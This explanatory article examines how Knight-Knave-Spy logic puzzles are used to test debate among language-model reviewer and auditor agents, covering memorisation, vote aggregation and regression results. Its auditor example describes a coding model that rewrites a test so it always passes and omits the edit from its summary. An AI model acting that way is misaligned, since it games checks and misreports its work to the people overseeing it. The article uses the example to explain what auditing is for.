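# Testing reviewer and auditor agents with Knight-Knave-Spy puzzles: what the puzzles measure and where they stop

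## What are reviewer agents, debates and Knight-Knave-Spy puzzles?

A Knight-Knave-Spy puzzle is a logic puzzle about a small group of players. Knights always tell the truth, knaves always lie, and spies may do either. Each player makes a statement, and the solver has to work out every player's role. In *Can LLM Agents Really Debate?*, Wu, Li and Li (2025) gave such puzzles to small teams of language models (the kind of AI system behind chatbots) and let the models argue over the answers. This matters beyond puzzles because similar teams can also check papers, code and the work of other AI systems, where it is much harder to tell whether the arguing helped.

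### Models that check work

In this literature, an agent is a language model that receives material and instructions, often with some tools, and returns a result. A reviewer agent looks for faults in a piece of work, such as a paper or a code change. Suppose a programmer rewrites the part of an online shop that adds up refunds. A reviewer agent compares the old and new versions and comments that the new loop stops one item early, so the last item on every order is never refunded. The programmer can check that comment in a minute and presumably wants to know about the mistake.

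An auditor agent looks for hidden faults, misconduct or sabotage in a piece of work or in another system. Suppose a company leaves a coding model to work overnight on getting a program to pass its tests. By morning every test passes. The auditor agent reads the log of the model's commands and finds that the model rewrote one of the tests so that it passes whatever the program does. The model's summary of the night's work leaves out that edit.

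The two jobs overlap, and a search for invented data in a submitted paper could be called either reviewing or auditing. They differ mainly in what they assume about the author. A reviewer can usually assume that mistakes are accidental and that the author wants them fixed, whereas an auditor has to allow for an author who doesn't want the work examined. In both jobs, a single model can miss a fault or report one that isn't there, and an obvious remedy is to use several models and have them discuss their findings.

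### Two kinds of debate

In multi-agent debate, several language models answer the same question, read each other's answers and reasons, and may revise their own before the system takes a joint answer, for instance by a vote. For example, three reviewer agents might check the refund code from earlier, with none assigned a side to defend. Two approve the change, and the third objects that it leaves out the last item. If the first two read that objection, trace the loop and see the gap, they change their verdicts and the team reports the bug.

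In judged debate, two debaters argue for opposing answers assigned to them, and a separate judge, human or model, decides. One debater would have to argue that the refund code is safe and the other that it is broken, whatever each would have concluded alone. The judge, who may read code less well than either debater, would then pick the better case. Wu and colleagues divide earlier work in much the same way, into judge-based systems, where a designated expert selects the most convincing argument, and consensus-driven systems, which take a majority vote or run further rounds until the answers converge.

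Judged debates and teams of peers also have different weaknesses. A judged debate can be no better than its judge, and Wu and colleagues list long-winded answers, the position in which an answer appears, and sycophancy (the habit of agreeing with whoever is speaking) among the things that sway model judges. A team of peers has no single judge to fool, but models with similar training tend to share mistakes, so discussion may only make them surer of the same wrong answer.

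The puzzle study uses the first kind, debate among peers. Each agent proposes a full solution, discusses the players one at a time with the others, can revise its solution, and then votes on each player's role. A supervisor model steps in only if the vote produces no consensus. No agent has instructions to defend an answer it does not hold, and Wu and colleagues list adversarial set-ups among the designs they did not explore. Their results therefore apply directly to peer debate, but extending them to two advocates arguing before a judge requires a further argument, which the study does not provide.

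### From normals to spies

Puzzles about truth-tellers and liars are older than the names "knight" and "knave". The philosopher Nelson Goodman published one anonymously in the *Boston Post* in 1931, about nobles who never lied and hunters who never told the truth. Maurice Kraitchik's *Mathematical Recreations* (1953) has another, about two island peoples, the Arbus and the Bosnins. The names "knight" and "knave" come from the logician Raymond Smullyan's *What is the Name of This Book* (1978). Smullyan opens his chapter on the puzzles with what he calls an old problem, then adds twenty of his own.

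Partway through the chapter he adds a third type, "normal" people, who sometimes lie and sometimes tell the truth. In his first puzzle with them, A, B and C are a knight, a knave and a normal person, in some order. A says "I am normal", B says "That is true", and C says "I am not normal". A cannot be the knight, since a knight would never claim to be normal. If A were normal, B's statement would be true, so B would be the knight and C the knave. But then C's statement would also be true, which is impossible for a knave. So A is the knave. B said A's false statement was true, so B cannot be the knight and must be normal, which leaves C as the knight.

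The spy is the character Smullyan called a normal. The name "spy" was in use by March 1993 on rec.puzzles, an internet discussion group, where one poster set a series of puzzles in which a knight, a knave and a spy come before a judge, and the spy lies or tells the truth "as it suits him". In *Knights, Knaves, Spies, and Spoilers*, a second poster, der Mouse (1993), worked through the series and found it very much in Smullyan's manner. der Mouse also stated a convention that usually goes unstated, that the players all know each other's roles and only the judge does not. A second convention, which matters for the example below, is that to "lie" is simply to say something false, so a spy who says something false counts as lying just as a knave does.

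Researchers who test language models have mostly kept to two roles. Mondorf and Plank (2024), in *Liar, Liar, Logical Mire*, built a set of 2,400 knight-and-knave puzzles with three to six characters each, and their way of writing a puzzle down shows exactly what a spy changes. Let Pᵢ stand for "player i is a knight" and Qᵢ for whatever player i claims. The whole puzzle is then one formula:

(P₁ ⇔ Q₁) ∧ (P₂ ⇔ Q₂) ∧ … ∧ (Pₙ ⇔ Qₙ)

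The double arrow means "if and only if", and ∧ means "and". Each bracket holds when a knight has said something true or a knave has said something false. A solution is any assignment of roles that makes every bracket hold, and Mondorf and Plank kept only the puzzles with exactly one solution. Adding spies changes each bracket to "player i is a spy, or (Pᵢ ⇔ Qᵢ)". A spy's statement does not constrain the spy's own role.

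Wu and colleagues built 1,800 puzzles with all three roles, 300 at each size from four to nine players. The knights, knaves and spies are characters in the puzzles, not the language models solving them. No model is told to lie to the others, so the set-up doesn't test whether a team can catch a dishonest member.

### A four-player puzzle, solved

The example that Wu and colleagues print has four players, who make these claims:

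- Rachel: Violet has the same role as I do.
- Violet: Rachel's statement is true.
- Olivia: exactly one of those two, Rachel and Violet, is telling the truth.
- Peter: exactly one of two claims holds, namely (1) the number of knaves among all four players is even, and (2) the number of liars among Rachel, Violet and Olivia is odd.

A game manager, whose hints are always true, adds that there is exactly one spy.

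Violet only vouches for Rachel, so their statements are either both true or both false. Olivia's claim that exactly one of them is truthful is therefore false whatever the roles are, so Olivia must be a knave or the spy.

The other observation is that Peter's claim (2) always holds, because the number of liars among the first three players is odd in every case. If Rachel and Violet are truthful, Olivia is the only liar of the three. If they are not, all three are lying. Peter said that exactly one of his claims holds, so he is in effect saying that claim (1) is false, i.e. that the number of knaves is odd.

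Now split on Rachel.

**Suppose Rachel's statement is true.** Then she and Violet share a role. Both have told the truth, so neither is a knave. There is only one spy, so both must be knights. Olivia is either the spy or a knave.

If Olivia is the spy, Peter is either a knight or a knave. If he is a knight, there are no knaves. Zero is even, so his statement is false, but knights always tell the truth. If he is a knave, there is one knave. One is odd, so his statement is true, but knaves always lie. Both cases lead to a contradiction, so Olivia is not the spy.

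So Olivia must be a knave. Rachel and Violet are knights, so Peter must be the spy. There is one knave, so Peter's statement is true, and since a spy may tell the truth, the solution is consistent.

**Suppose Rachel's statement is false.** Then she and Violet have different roles, and both have said something false, so one is a knave and the other is the spy. Since the spy is one of those two, Olivia must be a knave, which makes two knaves so far, and Peter must be a knight or a knave. If Peter is a knight, the number of knaves stays at two, which is even, so his statement is false. If he is a knave, the number rises to three, which is odd, so his statement is true. Both are impossible, whichever of Rachel and Violet is the spy.

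So the only solution, which matches the published one, is that Rachel and Violet are knights, Olivia is a knave and Peter is the spy. Solvers are most likely to get Peter wrong, because his statement is true and they may take him for a knight. He can't be one, because that would leave no spy among the players.

### Why there has to be a hint

The puzzle needs the game manager. Without the manager, all four players could be spies, since spies may say anything, including exactly what Rachel, Violet, Olivia and Peter said. An all-spies assignment fits any puzzle of this kind, whatever the players say, as long as each statement is either true or false. If another assignment also fits, the puzzle has at least two solutions, and the players' statements aren't enough to choose between them.

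It follows that statements alone can single out one answer only when that answer is "everyone is a spy". One of Smullyan's puzzles is an example. It is set on an island where knaves rank lowest, normals (spies) in the middle and knights highest, and it gives no hint about who is present. A says "I am of lower rank than B", and B says "That's not true!" A cannot be a knight, because nobody outranks a knight. If A were a knave, his claim would have to be false, so B would also be a knave, but B's denial would then be true. So A is normal. B cannot be a knight, because A would then rank below B and B's denial would be false. B cannot be a knave either, because the denial would then be true. So B is also normal.

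In the four-player example, three possible roles for each player make 81 assignments, and 16 of them fit the four statements. The hint that there is exactly one spy reduces those 16 to one. A hint that there are no spies would leave two. In both, Rachel and Violet are knights and Olivia is a knave, but Peter could be either a knight or a knave.

Other hints, such as Smullyan's "one of each", can serve the same purpose. No hint guarantees a unique answer, though, so the puzzle's writer has to check. In one of the 1993 puzzles, which also has one player of each role, A says that B is the spy, B says that C is the spy, and C points at one of the other two and says that he is the spy. der Mouse went through the cases and found that any of the three could be the spy.

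Both of the examples that Wu and colleagues print include the "exactly one spy" hint. With that hint, any one of the n players can be the spy and each of the other n − 1 is either a knight or a knave, so there are n × 2ⁿ⁻¹ possible assignments. Four players give 32, and the argument above ruled out 31 of them. Six players give 192, eight give 1,024 and nine give 2,304. A random guess would be right once in 32 tries on the smallest puzzles and once in 1,024 at eight players. A short program can check all 1,024 in well under a second and so prove that an answer is the only one. A solver who works in words has to rule out whole groups of assignments at a time, as the argument above did, and one early mistake can eliminate the right answer too.

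## Why test a debate on a puzzle with a known answer?

Suppose three reviewer agents read a report of a drug trial and correctly point out that its main result rests on a statistical test that is unreliable with so few patients. One agent may have learned about that weakness during training and recognised it. One may have worked it out alone from the numbers in the report. Or perhaps no agent saw the problem until one asked why two of the tables disagreed and another went back to check. The finished review reads the same in every case, so counting correct reviews doesn't show how the agents found the fault. Anyone paying for the team would want to know, because a debate multiplies the cost and the agents found the fault through debate only in the last case.

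Solving a Knight-Knave-Spy puzzle requires no knowledge of a field such as medicine or programming, because the prompt contains the rules, the players' statements and the game manager's hint. Wu and colleagues' opening instructions also show the method by solving a three-player puzzle line by line. So when a team starts with a wrong answer and ends with the right one, the improvement comes from an agent reasoning better, either alone or in reply to another, rather than from a fact about the outside world.

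A known answer also lets an observer tell whether every change of mind corrects a mistake or makes one, even halfway through the debate. That is often impossible when two reviewers argue over whether a trial had enough patients and one gives way.

### What the puzzle offers

Wu and colleagues give three reasons for choosing these puzzles. The reasoning is hard for both people and models, so shallow shortcuts shouldn't be enough. The debate can go one player at a time, which exposes decisions that a long maths problem would leave implicit. And every player has exactly one correct role, so scores are less noisy than for a summary or a common-sense question, which can have several good answers.

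The claim about clear answers holds up best, since nobody has to trust a grader's opinion of the solution.

The agents debate one player at a time, but the players' roles depend on each other. In the four-player example, the truth of Peter's statement depends on the number of knaves among all the players, so an agent can't determine his role without determining theirs. Yet under the debate instructions, each agent must consider only the player under discussion and ignore the other players' roles. After each discussion, the agents submit a new solution for everyone, so an exchange about Olivia can change an agent's mind about Peter. From the record, a reader can see which discussion came just before a change of mind, which is more than most tasks provide, but can't establish which argument caused the change.

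How hard the reasoning is depends on the solver. A model that has seen the puzzle before may not need to reason at all, and if a model always gets the puzzle right, a debate has nothing to correct. The claim that the puzzle isolates reasoning therefore needs evidence that the model hasn't seen it before and sometimes gets it wrong.

### Has the model seen it before?

Xie, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On Memorization of Large Language Models in Logical Reasoning*, built a tool for detecting memorised puzzles. It generates random knights-and-knaves puzzles (two roles, no spies) whose statements combine simpler claims with "and", "or", "not", "if" and "if and only if". A solver works out the answer. A "perturber" then makes a small change, such as replacing one person's statement, and checks that the solution is different.

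*Learning to Generate Formally Verifiable Step-by-Step Logic Reasoning via Structured Formal Intermediaries* (2026) includes a two-person puzzle adapted from this collection. Zoey says "Oliver is not a knight". Oliver says "Oliver is a knight if and only if Zoey is a knave". Zoey's statement means the two must be opposite types, whichever type she is. Oliver claims the same thing, so he is telling the truth, which makes him a knight and Zoey a knave. If the "not" is deleted, Zoey's statement means the two must be the same type, so Oliver's claim is false and both are knaves. A solver who repeats the remembered answer to the original gets the altered version wrong, even though both versions take the same few steps to solve by reasoning.

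Xie and colleagues turn this into a memorisation score:

memorisation score = accuracy × (1 − consistency ratio)

The consistency ratio is the share of solved puzzles that the model still solves after the change. Suppose a model solves 80 of 100 puzzles, and still solves 60 of those 80 after the perturber alters them. Its accuracy is 0.8, its consistency ratio is 0.75 and its score is 0.8 × (1 − 0.75) = 0.2. A low score is reassuring only when accuracy is high, because a model that solves nothing also scores zero.

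They then gave two models, Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o mini, extra training on up to 1,000 puzzles of each size. GPT-4o mini solved nearly all of the easier puzzles it had trained on. On the eight-person training puzzles, the memorisation score reached about 0.5, meaning that for roughly half of the whole set the model could solve the original puzzle but could not reliably solve a slightly altered version. When a puzzle made knights the liars and knaves the truth-tellers, accuracy dropped almost to zero. But training on puzzles of one size generally improved the models' results on other sizes, so they were learning something about the method as well as memorising answers.

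Changing only the names in a puzzle is a weak test. Mondorf and Plank replaced "knight" and "knave" with the invented words "jabba" and "tette" and found no substantial effect on performance. Xie and colleagues' rewordings, apart from the reversed roles, also lowered performance less than changes to the logic of a statement.

Exact repeats are easy to avoid. Xie and colleagues estimate that there are about 10²⁴ different eight-person puzzles of their kind and that about 30% have a unique solution, so a freshly generated one is almost certainly new. Wu and colleagues have released their puzzles, so anyone repeating the experiment with a later model should generate fresh ones.

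Models that have never seen this kind of puzzle are hard to find, because researchers now train models on them. The collection in *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) has 80,000 training puzzles with five to seven people each. Training doesn't guarantee that a model can solve the puzzles, though. In *Self-Improving Language Models with Bidirectional Evolutionary Search* (2026), two standard training methods produced little or no improvement in a very small model trained on 5,000 puzzles, because the puzzles were too hard for it.

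Practice might produce something between memory and reasoning. In *Beyond Memorization*, Gabay, Stanovsky and Peterfreund (2026) argue that memorisation is only the extreme case of matching a problem to a familiar template. They tested this on a related family of puzzles, in which each person can see some fact about the others but has to deduce whether it is true of themselves from what the others say. The classic version has children with muddy foreheads, and one of the new versions has gymnasts who know who else has reached the final. Most of the models they analysed coped well with the new stories, so they were not just repeating a text about muddy children. But accuracy fell sharply for all of them when each person could see only a random selection of the others. That change also makes the puzzle harder, so a missing template can't explain the whole fall. Gabay and colleagues reply that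 the same procedure, ruling out possible situations one by one, solves both versions.

Spies presumably offer some protection against memorised solutions. They change the rules of inference, so a template for two-role puzzles won't fit without adjustment. Wu and colleagues report no perturbation test that would measure how much this helps. The best evidence in their favour is that most of the agents' answers before any discussion were wrong, and a memorised solution would have shown up in those answers.

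### Is there anything left to correct?

Debate can improve results only where the models still make mistakes. According to *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026), a benchmark becomes obsolete once most models score above 90% on it, because it no longer separates different levels of ability. At around the same point, debate has little left to correct. If three agents each solve 90% of the puzzles and their mistakes are independent, at least two of them are right on 97.2%. Wu and colleagues used 100 puzzles for each set-up, so at that accuracy a majority vote would leave about three for debate to fix.

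*Rewarding Novel Deductions* (Ali, Wang and colleagues, 2026) has the most recent scores. It tested four fairly small open models on 700 of Xie and colleagues' puzzles, before and after training the models with a logic solver that checked their steps. The table lists these results with the older ones. A puzzle counts as solved only if the model gets every role right.

| Source | Solver | Roles | People in puzzle | Puzzles solved |
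|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mondorf and Plank | Llama 3 70B, no worked examples | 2 | 3 | 29–32% |
| | | 2 | 6 | 6–11% |
| Xie and colleagues | Best model apart from o1 | 2 | 2 | at most 70% |
| | | 2 | 8 | 11% |
| | o1 | 2 | 8 | 86% |
| | | 2 | 18 | 67% |
| Wu and colleagues | Agents before debate | 3 | 4 | 35% |
| | | 3 | 6 | 27% |
| | | 3 | 8 | 23% |
| Ali and colleagues | Four open models, untrained | 2 | 2–8, mixed | 53–58% |
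| | Same models after training | 2 | 2–8, mixed | 85–93% |

The sources use different puzzle sets and prompts, so small gaps between their scores mean little. Some failures also come from the format a model is told to use rather than from its logic. When Ali and colleagues asked the smallest untrained model to write its steps in formal notation as well as in words, its score fell from 53% to 19%.

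Even so, it is fairly clear that small models without special training still make many mistakes on puzzles of ordinary size. Wu and colleagues' agents, mostly small models from 2025, got about two-thirds of the four-player puzzles wrong when working alone. But a little training can remove most such mistakes. Ali and colleagues used only 300 training puzzles, and their best model's score rose from 56% to 93%.

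The puzzles in the debate study may already be too small to challenge stronger models. OpenAI's o1, a 2024 model that reasons at length before it answers, solved 86% of the eight-person puzzles. Published scores for the strongest models of 2026 are missing, but puzzles with eight or nine players are unlikely to give them much trouble, even with a spy. A debate between such models would probably need puzzles at least as large as the 18-person ones, where o1 failed a third of the time. It would also have to stop the agents from writing code, because 18 players with exactly one spy allow about 2.4 million assignments, which a program can check in seconds.

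### Ability stays in the experiment

Agents still differ in their skill at deduction when a puzzle requires no field knowledge. A team of good solvers will beat a team of poor ones even without a debate, and in Wu and colleagues' results, the accuracy of the opening answers was the strongest predictor of the final score. A high final score is therefore weak evidence that the debate helped. To measure the debate's effect, the experimenter has to score each agent alone first, then see how the scores change after the debate.

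Ability also affects the exchange, since an agent that can't solve a puzzle may be unable to follow another agent's correct solution. Psychologists who study groups use the term demonstrability for whether a member with the right solution can show the others that it is right. Laughlin and Ellis set out its conditions in 1986. The group must share a system of concepts, such as arithmetic or logic, and have enough information to solve the problem. The members who are wrong must be able to recognise the right solution when somebody proposes it. The member who is right must have the ability, motivation and time to demonstrate it.

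The puzzle supplies the shared rules and the information. A weaker agent's ability to recognise a proof depends on the model, while a stronger agent's ability to give one depends partly on the instructions. Wu and colleagues ask for opening explanations of under 100 words, but their own worked example, for a puzzle with only three players, runs to about 165. An agent with the right answer to an eight-player puzzle may not have enough space to prove it, so the others may see little more than an assertion. If they then fail to adopt the answer, they may not be ignoring a good argument. Larger puzzles would give strong models room to improve again, but would make this problem worse.

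How well a group of people does depends partly on whether a member who is right can prove it to the others. *Collective Versus Individual Induction* (Laughlin, VanderStoep and Hollingshead, 1991) compared four-person groups with sets of four people working separately to infer a hidden rule from examples. The groups did only as well as the second-best of the four individuals at finding correct hypotheses, but they matched the best at rejecting hypotheses that could not be right. A likely reason is that one counterexample can disprove a wrong rule, whereas a handful of examples can't prove a right one. A Knight-Knave-Spy puzzle has a complete proof, which makes it easier for a member who is right to convince the others.

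### What discussion does for people

The closest human precedent is a card puzzle that the psychologist Peter Wason devised in the 1960s. Four cards each have a letter on one side and a number on the other, and their visible sides show a vowel, a consonant, an even number and an odd number. The task is to name the cards you must turn over to test the rule that every card with a vowel has an even number on the other side.

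Most people choose the vowel and the even number. The right answer is the vowel and the odd number, because an odd card with a vowel on its back would break the rule. The even card can't break it, since the rule doesn't restrict what goes with a consonant. As in the spy puzzles, the answer can be proved from the information given. Only about 10% of people find it alone, according to *Reasoning as a social competence*. When Moshman and Geil had people discuss the task in small groups in 1998, between 70% and 80% solved it.

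A puzzle with a known answer can show that a group has improved, but it may not show whether argument was the cause, because people can also learn from each other without arguing. In *Collective Induction Without Cooperation?* (2007), Maciejovsky and Budescu replaced face-to-face discussion with competitive auctions, in which the participants' interests could conflict. The learning effects were as large as those of ordinary groups. Maciejovsky and Budescu attributed them to feedback from payoffs and the pooling of information.

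*DeliData* (Karadzhov, Stafford and Vlachos, 2021) is the largest set of Wason discussions with a written record. It contains 500 group chats, nearly all among paid workers on Mechanical Turk. Each participant first submitted an answer alone. The group, usually about three people, then discussed the problem in a chat window for a suggested five to seven minutes, after which everyone could revise their answer and submit again. Participants received two dollars, plus a one-dollar bonus for a correct answer.

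When members answered alone, 11% of the answers were exactly right, compared with 33% after the discussion. With partial credit for each card, the average score rose from 0.59 to 0.72, and 64% of the groups improved. Among the groups that ended with a correct answer, 43.8% had no member who had been right at the start, so nobody in them could have copied a correct first answer from a colleague. Either the discussion produced the solution or somebody found it on a second look.

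DeliData can't separate those two explanations because every group chatted between its first and second answers, with no comparison group that simply tried again. Karadzhov and colleagues also left out 160 chats that were too short, of poor quality or had too few active members, so the figures describe groups that at least held a conversation. The gain also varied with the participants. In 18 pilot groups of volunteers from a university psychology department, correct answers rose from 19% to 57%.

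Karadzhov and colleagues chose the task because it needs no prior knowledge, which is much the same reason Wu and colleagues chose theirs. That assumption is fair for human volunteers but not for language models, because Wason's puzzle is one of the most famous in psychology and its solution is all over the internet.

Shao (2026), in *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task*, replayed 100 of the DeliData groups with language models, giving each agent one human participant's first answer and letting the agents talk. With the version of the model that reasons before answering, 84.0% of the groups agreed on the correct cards. When Shao replaced the letters and numbers with the words "maple", "birch", "lantern" and "candle" but kept the logic the same, correct agreement fell to 24.7%, and agreement on a wrong answer rose from 12.0% to 74.0%.

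Shao doesn't claim to have proved memorisation, since the reworded rule was also less natural and ordinary words bring associations. But total agreement rose only from 96.0% to 98.7%. An observer without the answer key would have seen nearly unanimous teams in both cases and had no reason to trust one set more than the other.

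## What did the study find, and how far do its numbers go?

In Wu and colleagues' experiment, teams of language models solved many more puzzles after debating than before. The table shows the share of puzzles in which every role was identified correctly, for the team's joint answer and for the average agent.

| | Four players | Six players | Eight players |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team, before debate | 17.33% | 6.00% | 3.33% |
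| Team, after debate | 69.33% | 46.67% | 36.00% |
| Average agent, before debate | 35.33% | 27.11% | 22.66% |
| Average agent, after debate | 77.11% | 55.56% | 44.89% |

The team's gain shrinks as the puzzles grow, from 52.00 percentage points at four players to 32.67 at eight, and Wu and colleagues conclude that debate helps more on simpler puzzles. The gain as a share of the puzzles that the team first got wrong supports their conclusion, falling from 63% at four players to 43% at six and 34% at eight. The score grows by a larger factor on the larger puzzles, quadrupling at four players and rising almost elevenfold at eight, but this is a worse measure because a team that starts at 3% can easily multiply its score.

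Chance can't explain gains this large. The study used 100 puzzles for each set-up, but 17.33% of 100 isn't a whole number, so these figures must combine several set-ups, though Wu and colleagues don't say which. The figures are all consistent with 150 debates at each size. With that many debates, chance might move a score by about eight points either way.

The gains may still be limited to tasks where an agent can prove its answer to the others. *Talk Isn't Always Cheap* (2025) found that debate always lowered accuracy on *CommonsenseQA*, a set of common-sense questions, including in teams where stronger models outnumbered weaker ones.

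### Why the vote does worse than the voters

The team's joint answer scores lower than the average agent, both before and after the debate. This is surprising because people usually take a vote to get a better answer than a typical voter would give.

The agents vote on each player's role separately. If two agents in a team of three have the complete solution, they outvote the third on every player, so when the team is wrong, at most one agent has solved the puzzle. With four players, the average agent initially solves 35.33% of the puzzles and the team solves only 17.33%. If both figures describe three-agent teams, one agent must have had the complete solution in at least 65% of the puzzles that the team initially got wrong. The same calculation gives at least 67% for six players and 60% for eight.

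So in most of the early failures, one agent had already solved the puzzle but the other two outvoted it. In those cases, the debate only had to spread the existing solution. Whether the team did better than its best member working alone is a separate question.

Some correct solutions never spread to the other agents. After the debate, the average agent still scored eight or nine points higher than the team. By the same reasoning, one agent had the complete solution in at least 76% of the remaining failures with four players, 50% with six and 42% with eight. Using the answer of one of the three agents, picked at random after the debate, would have worked better than voting.

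### Who settles the ties

The vote on a player's role can also end without a winner. In a team of three, this happens when each agent names a different role. A supervisor model, for which Wu and colleagues suggest gpt-5, then receives the full puzzle and the whole debate and decides. The debaters included the smaller gpt-5-mini and gpt-5-nano, so the supervisor was probably a better solver than any debater.

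Wu and colleagues don't report how often the supervisor stepped in or how they scored ties in the opening vote. If opening ties counted as mistakes and gpt-5 settled final ties, some of the team's improvement came from a model that took no part in the debate.

The agents' own scores don't have this problem, because each agent submits its final answer before any supervisor sees it. They rose by 41.78 points at four players, 28.45 at six and 22.23 at eight. These gains are smaller than the team's but still large, and they are the safer figures to quote.

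### What went with a good result

Wu and colleagues ran a regression on 745 debates to estimate how much the accuracy of the final answer changes with each feature of a debate when the other features stay the same. They used smooth accuracy, the share of roles that the team got right, so a coefficient of 0.01 means one percentage point.

| Feature | Coefficient | Standard error | Significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
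| Share of roles right at the start | 0.600 | 0.100 | yes |
| No clear majority at the start | 0.085 | 0.020 | yes |
| Each additional agent | 0.066 | 0.014 | yes |
| Each additional player in the puzzle | −0.030 | 0.007 | yes |
| Order in which players come up | 0.035 | 0.019 | no |
| Agents see each other's confidence | 0.023 | 0.017 | no |
| Second pass through the players | 0.019 | 0.015 | no |

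The features account for about 39% of the variation between debates (R-squared = 0.393). The rest comes from things the regression leaves out.

The first coefficient means that a team whose opening answers are ten points better finishes about six points better. Some of the gap would close even if the agents answered again without talking, because a bad start is partly bad luck. We therefore can't conclude from this coefficient alone that debate helps weak starters catch up.

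The lack of a significant result also doesn't rule out an effect. Given the standard errors, the effect of a second pass could be anywhere from about minus one point to plus five, and the effect of showing agents each other's confidence scores has a similar range. The order of discussion could make a difference of up to seven points, as much as the estimated effect of an extra agent. Wu and colleagues conclude that these choices matter little. *M3MAD-Bench* (2026), a broad comparison of debate methods, supports that conclusion for a second pass, since it found that extra rounds brought little benefit.

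The result on order applies only to the order in which the team discussed the players. Wu and colleagues compared a fixed order with one that the agents chose, which affected whether the team discussed Rachel or Peter first. The puzzle results don't rule out an effect from which agent speaks first. *When Order Matters* (2026) studies that question by moving a strong agent to different positions around two weaker agents that speak in sequence.

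Early disagreement is harder to interpret. Debates that opened with no clear majority answer, a condition Wu and colleagues call "initial chaos", ended 8.5 points higher. They take this as evidence that moderate disagreement leads to productive discussion. But the regression uses a yes-or-no variable for chaos, so it can't distinguish moderate disagreement from severe. In a second regression, on how much the agents agreed during the debate, the same variable has a negative coefficient (−0.117), and there they call the chaos "excessive".

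At least two other explanations are possible. A team that starts without a majority has no wrong majority to overcome. It may also be more likely to finish without one, in which case the supervisor, gpt-5, decides. Wu and colleagues could see how much of the 8.5 points remains by rerunning the regression without the debates in which the supervisor stepped in.

### A bigger team or a better one?

In the regression, a fourth agent adds 6.6 points. But the agent Wu and colleagues added was the strongest, so the team became stronger as well as larger. The regression adjusts for the accuracy of the opening answers, which removes some of the new agent's advantage, but not for how well that agent argues or spots mistakes later. A fourth agent also makes 2–2 splits possible, which give the supervisor more to decide. *Literature Review Of Multi-Agent Debate For Problem-Solving* (2025) notes that odd-sized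 teams avoid such recurring ties.

*RedDebate* (2025), which uses debate to make models' answers safer, has the same difficulty. Its error rate fell when Gemini 1.5 Flash-8B and GPT-4o mini joined the original three agents, but the paper acknowledges that part of the improvement may come from the added models being stronger.

Other evidence on team size is mixed. *M3MAD-Bench* tested teams of two to six agents and found that larger teams generally did better. It attributes this to the greater chance that at least one agent reasons correctly. If so, the gain comes more from the number of agents than from their discussion. The literature review reports one study in which results got slightly worse between two and four agents, and another that found three to be ideal. Wu and colleagues call team size one of the two strongest predictors of success when they present their regression, but say in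 their conclusion that it has only limited influence. Their experiment supports neither statement. A better test would add a fourth agent of average ability, or a second copy of one already in the team.

Their claim about diversity has a similar weakness. A team of three different strong models (gemini-2.5-flash, gpt-5-mini and gpt-5-nano) got the best results, doing a little better than three copies of gpt-5-nano. Wu and colleagues attribute the difference to diversity, but the mixed team may have done better because gemini-2.5-flash or gpt-5-mini is better at these puzzles than gpt-5-nano. Wu and colleagues class all three models as strong solvers, but models in the same class can still differ in accuracy. To isolate the effect of diversity, the study would also need a team of three gemini-2.5-flash agents and a team of three gpt-5-mini agents, so that it could compare the mixed team with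 the average of the three uniform teams.

The effect of strength is much clearer. A team of three strong copies beat a team of three weak ones at every puzzle size. Showing agents each other's confidence, changing the order of discussion or adding a second pass through the players made almost no difference for the weak team.

Debates with more agents had more agreement (a regression coefficient of 0.111), but that is partly built into the measure, since four agents choosing among three roles always include two who agree, and the measure counts those two as a majority. It is more useful to know that when a strong agent began in the minority, agreement was about ten points lower but final accuracy was no worse. When a good solver disagrees with two poor ones, the team is probably better off for having the argument, though Wu and colleagues treat the lower agreement as a loss of quality.

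### Leaving a wrong majority

Wu and colleagues also recorded, for each agent in each round (the discussion of one player), whether it began in the majority, in the minority or in a team with no majority, and whether its answer was right at the start and at the end of the round.

Agents that began in a correct majority were still correct afterwards more than 97% of the time, whatever the model. Agents that began in a wrong majority could recover only by giving up an answer that at least one other agent shared, and most did not. Gemini-2.5-flash recovered in 34.4% of such cases and gpt-5-mini in 30.0%. The smaller gemini-2.5-flash-lite recovered in only 3.6% in the study's default team of one strong, one medium and one weak agent.

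The 3.6% is one model's recovery rate in one team, and that model's rate was noticeably different with other teammates. *Minority Sentinel* (He, Qiao and colleagues, 2026) nevertheless cites it as a fact about weak models in general. The paper also cites it as a sign that agents abandon correct judgments to fit in with the majority, but the figure covers only agents that were wrong to begin with.

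Wu and colleagues attribute the low rate to majority pressure. A model that can't recognize its own mistake would produce the same low rate without that pressure, and flash-lite is one of the weakest solvers in the study. There is also some sign that agents tended to stick to their own answers. Agents in the minority kept right answers more readily than they corrected wrong ones, even though the group disagreed with them in both cases.

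Shu (2026), in *Unanimity Without Persuasion*, found a similar pattern in work closer to reviewing. Seven models judged whether pieces of code were correct, first separately and then after reading each other's verdicts and reasons. On the 291 pieces for which every model gave a readable verdict throughout, unanimous verdicts rose from 39.5% to 95.2% after one round, while accuracy changed by less than a percentage point. Of the verdicts that changed, 96.3% moved towards the majority the models had seen. After three rounds, every wrong decision was unanimous. Those 291 pieces were easier than the ones Shu had to drop, so the figures may not hold for the most disputed code. Having the models reconsider without seeing any other model's verdict reproduced 79.6% of the rise in unanimity. Much of the apparent influence between models may therefore come from each model independently revising its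 verdict in the same direction.

Agents in the puzzle study rarely overturn a wrong majority, but Wu and colleagues estimate that doing so raises the final score more than any other kind of move. Suppose Rachel is a knight, but two of three agents call her a knave. If one of those two changes its answer, the vote on Rachel becomes correct, and in a four-player puzzle the team's smooth accuracy rises by 25 points. Agents very often stay in a correct majority, but this doesn't raise the score because the team's answer was already right.

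Part of the result is arithmetic, because a team that starts with a wrong answer can't finish with the right one unless someone corrects a mistake. The weight also grows with the size of the puzzle, even though each role then makes up a smaller part of the score. This may be because correcting one role in a large puzzle leads an agent to correct others that depend on it. Or perhaps only strong agents manage such corrections on hard puzzles, and they raise the score in other ways too.

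This doesn't mean that agents should defy majorities more often. Wu and colleagues found that leaving a correct majority does more damage as the puzzles get larger. A study by He and colleagues looked at 686 questions on which three agents were still split two to one after debating. The lone agent was right on 25.5% of them, so always siding with it would have fixed 175 answers and spoiled 511.

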